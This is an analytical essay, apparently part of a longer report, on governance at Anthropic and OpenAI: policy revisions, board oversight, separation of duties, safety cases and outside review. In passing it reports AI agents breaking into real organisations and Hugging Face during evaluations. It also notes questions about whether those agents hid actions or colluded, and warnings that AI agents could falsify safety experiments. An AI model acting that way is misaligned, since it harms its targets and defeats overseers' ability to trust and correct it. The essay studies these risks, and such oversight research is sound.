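A model counts as highly capable if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. It does so if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

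| Situation in which Anthropic lacks adequate safeguards | Before 24 February 2026 | Under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its model is highly capable and no competitor will soon have one | Pause | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Its model is highly capable and every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
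| Its model is highly capable and a close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause, unless it used the exception for reckless rivals | No required delay |
| Its model could help amateurs make biological weapons but is not highly capable | Pause | No required delay, though Anthropic says it will maintain its existing protections |

The two remaining duties depend on Anthropic having "clear evidence" that it is ahead or "strong evidence" that its competitors are careful, and it concedes that it will often not know enough to tell. If it doesn't know, it may continue. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate before going ahead. Now anyone inside the company who wants to invoke the duty to delay must first establish facts that competitors have good reasons to keep secret. The burden of proof shifted in a similar way at NASA before *Challenger*, although NASA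 never put the change in writing.

Anthropic may still pause whenever it likes, as it made explicit in version 3.1, and it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But a company doesn't need a policy to let it pause, and Anthropic wouldn't be breaking a promise if it chose not to.

### The case for calling it capture

Critics can argue that Anthropic made its pause commitment for a time when stopping would be expensive, then loosened it as that time approached. They can add that the people bound by the commitment were the ones who loosened it, and that they didn't need anyone outside the company to agree.

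There is little dispute that the rule was meant to make Anthropic pause even when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, since a company doesn't need a rule to make it pause when pausing has no downside. Anthropic now describes its earlier policy as a commitment to reduce its own risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That description omits the exception for reckless rivals, but it is fair to the main promise.

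On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own, but wouldn't have triggered an automatic pause. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway. The company says it has not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while less careful competitors carried on. It therefore changed the rule before the rule had forced it to stop, and the timing could reflect sensible planning or an early escape from the commitment.

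Anthropic had relaxed smaller requirements before. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval for them from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed, poorer tests. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders because, it said, the threats in question didn't depend on employees stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Both explanations are plausible, but each change made the policy easier for Anthropic to comply with, and Anthropic itself judged whether its reasons were good enough.

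The definition of "highly capable" may matter more. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other causes of progress weakened and the overall rate stayed the same. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), METR has since found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with AI's help. This is a different measurement, since a company can build models faster without doubling the rate at which AI as a whole improves. But it is close enough that the exact definition could soon determine whether Anthropic has a duty to delay, and Anthropic controls both the definition and the judgement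 of whether it has been met.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose revisions to it. They also normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough for work to continue. But the board, which includes directors from outside the company, must approve any revision, so the claim that the people bound by the rule changed it is only partly right.

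After Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity. The pledge weakens their financial motive to expand the company, but people can also want a company to grow because they believe in it.

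### Could the Long-Term Benefit Trust have refused?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against shareholders' profits. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form doesn't make directors answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with five trustees. It holds a special share that carries no right to profits but lets the Trust elect directors.

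Anthropic's board must consult the trustees when it revises the policy, but it doesn't need their consent. The procedure was much the same before February 2026. The critics are therefore right that no outsider could veto the revision, unless the independent directors count as outsiders.

The Trust could still put pressure on the board by replacing directors. NPR reports that it can appoint four of the seven, a majority. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects only three by itself and needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove a fourth. The founders are likely to control that committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, will sit on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If the founders do control it, the trustees can't appoint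 a majority against their wishes. These details come from the filings for the share sale, so they may not describe the board that voted in February.

The founders can also remove the Trust altogether if all seven of them and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, for example, delaying a model by a couple of months for extra tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has low expectations of the Trust because, he says, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*).

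The new policy does give the Trust one important power. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors are imposing similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The old rule would usually have forbidden that decision. Now the trustees, who have no financial stake, can refuse it, but only if somebody first accepts that the comparison with competitors played "a major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and reject Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

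### Is it futile to pause alone?

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it presented the rewrite as the product of more than two years' experience. Its main argument, about collective action, was that the danger to society depends on all developers, so if a careful one stops, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic also argued that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence the rest of the industry.

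This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company. Its weakness is that every frontier developer can make it, just as each team working on human feedback could once point to the others. It also assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits Anthropic with starting a "race to the top", in which competitors copy responsible practices because they attract talented staff. If so, competitors might copy a pause too, although a pause requires a far greater sacrifice than most of the practices they have copied so far.

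Anthropic replaced the old promise with new duties to publish. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which the company says are "not hard commitments", and it publicly grades its own progress towards them. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers remain and why it thinks the benefits justify them. Anthropic hopes that public goals will push teams to do safety work that conflicts with commercial priorities.

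Some evidence suggests that the Roadmap has had this effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons filters, and compared the results with those of outsiders who had tried to do the same for rewards. The work was demanding, though Anthropic says it had expected to succeed.

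The Risk Reports also give outsiders specific claims to dispute. In the February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing some unpublished material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The old form of promise required a pause if safeguards were inadequate, but an inadequate argument in a Risk Report does not automatically lead to one.

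Critics doubt that publication will restrain a company under pressure. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a developer could write a report that met every formal requirement and revealed little. He also questions Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the share-sale documents to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to build better AI.

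Anthropic then slowed down on its own, at least briefly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

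This is good evidence that Anthropic will still accept some delay without a rule requiring it. It is weaker evidence about a long or very expensive pause, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, whereas Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement. That might suggest that investors don't always punish caution, but unconfirmed rumours of a major Anthropic breakthrough had circulated over the weekend and could also have raised the price.

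The revision meets more of the standard for capture than anything on the public record at OpenAI. The original text was specific, the change is plain, and the people who proposed it stood to gain. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have happened without them. If the independent directors and trustees heard the argument about competitors, had the means to test it and freely agreed, then Anthropic made an honest revision, which may still have been a mistake. If they had only the executives' account, or objected and lost, weak capture is the better description. The board's papers from February, including the trustees' advice, would do much to settle the question.

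### What the August Risk Report disclosed

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period up to 15 July, includes a chapter on failures in the company's safety processes. In the largest failure, Anthropic ran its models for some of its contractors for eleven months without classifiers, the automated filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. The total reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* works out at about 400,000 chats a day.

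Anthropic missed the gap when it assessed the same danger in its February report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how the company later raised its original estimate of the risk, though no higher than "low". In an account carried by Webull, Anthropic said it had fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

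The filters were among the protections Anthropic had promised to keep, so the failure was serious even if no contractor did anything wrong. It may also have been a sign of capture, depending on how it began. If somebody left the filters off because they got in the way of contractors' work, that was cutting corners. If engineers built a new system and forgot to connect it to the filters, that was an ordinary error, and the lesson is that nobody was checking whether the filters were on.

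The report also raised the estimated risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed this mainly to greater uncertainty after its models broke into real organisations during cyberattack evaluations. Those break-ins had gone undetected for months.

A review in 2024 had found much smaller lapses. Besides the three-day delay, Anthropic found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Leaving these out can make a model look less dangerous than it is, though Anthropic judged the effect to be small. It found the problem by comparing its work with the policy line by line. That method works for tests that leave a written record, but it would not reveal missing filters unless somebody also checked the systems themselves.

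Anthropic's disclosure of embarrassing facts is evidence of candour, and so counts against capture. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought moderately better of the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to, provided it was not leaving out the worst. A company whose managers controlled safety information for commercial ends would be unlikely to publicise 133 million unfiltered exchanges just before selling shares.

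Anthropic still decides which failures are "noteworthy" enough to report. The best protection against Anthropic omitting the worst ones is the requirement to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people. Until July, all regular staff were entitled to see the complete report. Anthropic restricted access because some of the information was so sensitive, which is reasonable for a company with more than 5,000 employees, but fewer people can now notice an omission.

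Disclosure is also better evidence of how a company handles mistakes than of how it makes decisions. A company could be frank about a filter that somebody forgot to switch on and still let the people responsible for a launch overrule those who wanted to delay it. A record of staff objections and their outcomes would be better evidence about decisions, as it would be at OpenAI.

### Two resignations

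Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026, about two weeks before the company rewrote its policy. In a public letter he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. His comments on Anthropic were milder and less specific. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at the company, where he said people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not accuse anyone of overruling a safety objection, and the letter doesn't mention the pause commitment. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt production pressure, or something like it, but it doesn't show what the pressure changed.

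Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September, criticised the safety practices of both Anthropic and OpenAI much more directly, writing that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He also warned that some of the people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. In November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where demonstrators called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

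If Coxon is right about the danger, Anthropic could be reckless even if it followed its policy perfectly. His charge applies equally to a company that never made Anthropic's promise, so it can't show that the revision made Anthropic reckless. Amodei responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He accepted part of the warning but not the claim that Anthropic should stop by itself.

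*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three other former employees and two people familiar with the company said Anthropic had at times struggled to preserve its cautious culture as it grew. A spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its original vision. Rapid hiring could dilute such a culture without anyone intending it, because most of the early staff came from the AI safety community and most of a workforce of thousands can't. Anthropic could check whether this has affected its decisions by comparing how often newer and longer-serving managers agree to delay a model when safety staff ask.

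## Separation of duties inside a developer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the safety policy and normally also decide whether a risk assessment is good enough for work to continue. Separation of duties would divide those powers, so that nobody could both do a critical piece of work and approve it. Banks and computer engineers adopted the rule mainly to prevent fraud and intrusion, but a safety-focused company also needs it to guard against honest mistakes.

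### Where the rule comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder (1975), lists principles for designing secure computers. Separation of privilege is the principle that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one, because different people can hold the keys, and one person's mistake or dishonesty is then not enough to open it. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

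In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses worry less than armies about secrecy and more about false records. When a company buys something, one employee should place the order, another should record the delivery, a third should record the invoice and a fourth should authorise payment. An employee who did all four jobs could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson also wanted to stop anyone who certifies a procedure from carrying it out. By the same reasoning, the people who define a dangerous capability in a safety framework should not decide whether a model has it.

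Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after ignoring this rule. Nick Leeson ran both trading and the settlement of trades at its Singapore futures office, so he could hide his losses in an account he controlled. The Board of Banking Supervision, which investigated the collapse, put the losses at £827 million. The bank's internal auditors had recommended separating the two jobs in 1994, but managers left Leeson in charge of both.

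### Seven jobs in one release

Releasing an AI model involves at least seven jobs: building the model, testing it, writing the safety case, attacking that case, approving the release, stopping it if necessary, and auditing whether everyone else did their jobs.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in April. The testers find that it can't guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and the author of the safety case relies on their result. The person assigned to attack the safety case then notices that the testers never gave the model a search tool that customers will have. Repeating the test would take two weeks. An approver who is also responsible for the April launch has a reason to call the objection minor. Months later, an auditor can check whether anyone answered the objection and whether testers left out the same tool before other releases.

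| Job | Who should not do it | What can go wrong if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model | The team that builds it | They stop looking once the model passes, or train it to pass |
| Attacking the safety case | Its author | The author raises only objections that the case already answers |
| Approving the release | Anyone who builds the model or is responsible for its launch date | A late launch hurts the approver more than a missed fault does |
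| Approving a restart after a stop | The team that had to stop | The team fixes the fault it knows about and doesn't look for others |
| Auditing the process | Anyone who designed it or did another of the jobs | The auditor judges their own work |

Many people can safely share the power to stop work. A builder who sees something alarming should be able to halt a run immediately, because a needless stop usually only delays the work. Restarting is riskier. Before OpenAI resumed its cyberattack tests on 7 July 2026, someone with separate authority over the restart might have asked what else staff had noticed since May and learned about the agents' message board.

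A company with 30 employees can't give every job to a different team. The people who build the model could write the first draft of the safety case, because they know the model best, and the testers could also look for flaws in the safety case. But the company should still leave approval to people who neither build the model nor need it to launch on time.

### When two checks are barely better than one

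Dividing the jobs helps only if the people doing them make different mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If their misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults and the correlation is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12 per cent. Of every 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20 and the second catches 8 of those, whereas an equally skilled independent reviewer would catch 16. An independent reviewer who missed 60 per cent of all faults would also catch 8, so a company may gain more from a mediocre reviewer with a different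 outlook than from a second expert who thinks like the first.

A shared blind spot can produce this correlation. Imagine 900 faults, 100 of which neither of two reviewers would think to look for. Each reviewer also misses 80 of the other 800, independently. Each therefore misses 180 faults, or 20 per cent, and both miss 108, or 12 per cent. Adding a third reviewer with the same blind spot would reduce the share missed by everyone only to about 11 per cent. Adding one who also missed 20 per cent of faults, but independently of the first two reviewers, would reduce it to 2.4 per cent.

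The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative. A developer could estimate its own by planting known faults in models or test environments and recording which ones each group of reviewers missed.

Two reviewers who report to the same manager know which answer that manager wants to hear, so their judgments are often correlated. Shared data has a similar effect. In NASA's Flight Readiness Review, four approvals could rest on one analysis. If the people who write, attack and approve a safety case all use the same test results, an error in the test can mislead all of them.

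Deadlines make separate teams skip the same slow checks. When two OpenAI employees asked for better monitoring, executives cited the release schedule. A second monitoring team with the same deadline would probably have received the same answer.

Shared beliefs are harder to remove. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes David Robinson describing a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints". The extra layers of protection he wanted may fail together if the people designing them share that confidence. Beliefs can also spread between organisations, as they apparently did before the evaluation incidents of 2026.

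AI systems may add another source of correlation as they take over research. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that AI agents could falsify safety experiments, put faults into code or fail to report another system's harmful behaviour. They recommend against relying on AI to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. If copies of one model both wrote and reviewed code, they would probably overlook many of the same faults, even if they were honest. A developer should therefore separate duties between AI systems as well as between people.

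### When reviewers gain from silence

Clark and Wilson conceded that separation fails if employees conspire, and suggested choosing people for a task at random so that conspirators could not count on working together. The economist Jean Tirole analysed the problem more formally in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). His model has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker's output depends on his effort and on how favourable his conditions are, but the owner sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes gets proof of the conditions, which she can hide but can't forge, and sometimes learns nothing.

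If conditions are favourable and the owner doesn't know, the worker can reach his target with little effort. He therefore gains if the supervisor hides her proof of those conditions, and he can share the gain with her through money or favours. The owner can prevent this by making honest reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as her silence is worth to the worker, or by reducing what the worker gains from her silence. In Tirole's model, the owner can do at least as well with a contract that removes the reason to collude as with one that tolerates collusion.

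Suppose a team leader will get a £100,000 bonus if a model launches on time, and a reviewer has evidence that would delay it. The leader would be willing to pay the reviewer almost £100,000 to keep quiet, so the company must make reporting worth about that much to the reviewer. If the company cuts the bonus to £20,000, it needs to offer the reviewer only about £20,000. Large rewards for launching therefore make honest review more expensive. The leader can also offer favours instead of cash, such as supporting the reviewer's promotion or going easy on the reviewer's own project later.

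At an AI company, a reviewer and the person whose work they review might not need to make a deal. If both own shares that will rise after a successful launch, the reviewer already gains from staying silent about problems. Paying reviewers only in cash would weaken that incentive, though it could make the job harder to fill.

Tirole's model fits the hiding of clear warnings better than it fits honest misjudgement. NASA's engineers didn't have to conceal their analysis of the O-rings, because they believed it. Safety evidence is also rarely as clear as the supervisor's proof in his model. A company that paid reviewers for every fault they reported might get a long list of trivial ones.

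### Proposals for AI developers

*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts a system that banks and other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and must manage them every day. The second line is made up of specialists who advise those teams, challenge their decisions and monitor their work. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the first two lines work and reports to the board of directors instead of to managers.

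In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also warned that internal audit slows work down, depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice and can be captured by senior managers. Having auditors report to the board offers some protection, but much less if the chief executive can still choose the head of audit or cut the audit budget.

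Banks have had mixed results with the three lines. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto (2015), in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute on a "four lines of defence" model, found weaknesses in all three. Risk-takers in the first line had the wrong incentives, staff in the second lacked independence and expertise, and the risk assessments of internal auditors in the third could be inadequate and subjective. A developer could adopt all three lines and still have the problems they were meant to solve.

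A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. The people who build it may then be its first users, and there is no release to trigger the usual request for approval. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that governance of such internal use appeared to be absent. They proposed an Internal Deployment Team and a separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce rules on who may use a model and for what, using technical monitoring and human review.

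They also recommended testing models before internal use for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Requiring some of this may not take new laws. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that most uses of the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

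Training can be dangerous even before anyone at the company uses the finished model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments about deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should also explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes designing it, training it and adding safeguards. The attack on Hugging Face supports the broader approach, because the research prototype mainly responsible would never have reached a pre-release review.

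### OpenAI's plan for safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documents "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because the company did not yet know how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

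*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a procedure that divides the safety review of a training run among several people. The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for its safety case. Another employee writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the claims.

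A written dissent addresses a problem NASA had with *Columbia*, when engineers' worries about the wing never reached the mission management team. It also leaves a record for auditors. But a training team can respond to an objection without resolving it, perhaps by writing that it considers the risk acceptable. The approvers could prevent this by requiring the dissenter to state whether the response was satisfactory. The dissent will also be weaker if its author reports to whoever leads the training run.

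All three vetoes belong to senior managers, who may share data, deadlines and beliefs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues for vetoes at several levels, ideally including the board and technical staff. More vetoes would allow more needless delays, but a delay is usually easier to correct than a dangerous run. If nobody can overrule the head of safety, executives also have a stronger reason to appoint someone agreeable, so the board should have a say in the appointment.

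Under the guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. Saltzer and Schroeder called a similar idea "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless somebody has permission. OpenAI's rule helps when people ignore an alert, but not when they examine it and let the run continue, as on-call staff did on 27 June.

卜 reports that OpenAI also plans to consider safety in the performance reviews of those who lead training runs. This gives leaders a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to understate any that happen. Reliable records would make incidents harder to understate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to store transcripts of agents' activity where nobody can later edit them.

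### What is in force

By the end of November 2026, only some of these measures were in force, and mostly by the companies' own account.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Three lines of defence with internal audit | Schuett's proposal; OpenAI has comparable parts in its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee |
| A team and a board to supervise internal use | A proposal by Stix and colleagues |
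| Written dissents and vetoes before frontier training | OpenAI said in September that it was introducing them |
| Safety reviews between stages of development | In force, according to OpenAI |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |

In August 2026, before it published the guidelines, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test safeguards. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted frontier training after the September pause on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. If OpenAI published the dissent about that restart, with secrets removed, outsiders could judge how well the new procedure worked.

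The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes reviews at later stages too. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says it has also introduced safety cases. But OpenAI's decisions only "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't guarantee that the group sees every decision.

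OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, also covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. For internal use, it covers only the risk that models will get round human oversight, and not other risks such as an employee misusing a model with weak safeguards.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit, although Trump called it "morally binding". thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has presented its agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

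The accord covers six companies. OpenAI's guidelines cover only OpenAI, but they specify more closely who does what before a training run. The accord's board committee could add a check on the managers who hold OpenAI's three vetoes, because directors sit above those managers. OpenAI already has such a committee, so the accord may change more at companies without one. Directors who hear only from managers will miss what the managers miss, so Schuett's internal auditors would give the directors a second source of information.

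### Can separate reviewers know enough?

The main objection to separation is that safety staff who work apart from engineers lose technical knowledge and influence, both of which NASA's safety staff lacked. Engineers may also stop thinking about safety if they see it as another department's job.

This last effect can undo the benefit of a second check. Suppose two reviewers each rely on the other and become less careful, so that each misses 40 per cent of faults instead of 20. If their misses are independent, 16 per cent of faults get past both, which is little better than one careful reviewer. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 28 per cent get past both, which is worse than one careful reviewer. A company should therefore measure what each reviewer finds alone, and hold builders responsible for their model's safety even when somebody else will check it.

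Defenders of separation reply that reviewers can know what the engineers know without reporting to the same managers. A reviewer can sit beside the engineers, read the same logs and run experiments on the same model, while someone outside the product team sets the reviewer's pay and decides on promotion. Approval can stay with people who don't depend on the launch. Engineers would have to share information with reviewers routinely, since they could otherwise defeat the arrangement by withholding it.

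A developer should protect both the people who supply the analysis and those who sign the approval, which NASA's technical authority failed to do. This protection will not remove every shared mistake, because reviewers who work with a team every day may adopt its beliefs. The person who writes the dissent should therefore probably come from elsewhere in the company, even if they know the model less well.

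Reviewers' careers are the hardest thing to separate from executive control, because executives can dismiss a reviewer whatever the organisation chart looks like. OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, along with Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, days after it published the training guidelines. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three wrote that staff could not know where the line was if last month's normal conduct was now grounds for dismissal. OpenAI replied that it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

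OpenAI could make its assurances easier to believe by requiring its board's Safety and Security Committee to approve the dismissal of anyone who writes safety cases or dissents. The committee could still let managers fire someone who had leaked secrets, but colleagues would know that somebody outside the dispute had seen the evidence and agreed.

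## Outside reviewers and what they depend on

Even if OpenAI's board committee had to approve dismissals, the people who review its models would still work for OpenAI. Outside reviewers don't, but they may need the company's money, its data or its permission to publish. To judge how independent they are, one can ask who selects and pays them, who sets the scope of the review, who controls publication, and who can stop the work under review.

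A developer that chooses its own auditor can improve its chance of a favourable report, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose that 70 per cent of qualified auditors would object to a model's safeguards. If a regulator picks one at random, the developer has a 30 per cent chance of a report with no objections. If the developer can sound out three auditors and hire one who doesn't object, its chance rises to about 66 per cent.

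Payment matters too. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

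### Boeing's employees and the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing chose them, paid them and decided whether to promote them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated, and its final report in September 2020 cited a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who performed duties for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue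 pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also learned that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and had called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

Some of the overruled engineers worked for the FAA. Its specialists wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart. They also objected to a change in lightning protection on Boeing's 787. FAA managers sided with Boeing both times. The specialists' government salaries protected them from Boeing, but managers who wanted to accommodate the company could still overrule them.

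In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each new employee a manufacturer chose for this work, and banned supervisors from interfering with them. It also limited what the FAA could delegate before checking a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots would react. Boeing still paid the reviewers. In February 2024, an expert panel created under the act found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

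### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI didn't pay them, but METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July 2026, and nearly all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they had worked together or hidden their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, which was reasonable because some tasks were impossible. But the agreement excluded how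 the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs had worked. The investigators therefore couldn't examine why staff had let the tests continue, which is the most important question for anyone looking for capture.

METR was free to describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the public report. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some others. METR could also state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had removed anything important. It wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions.

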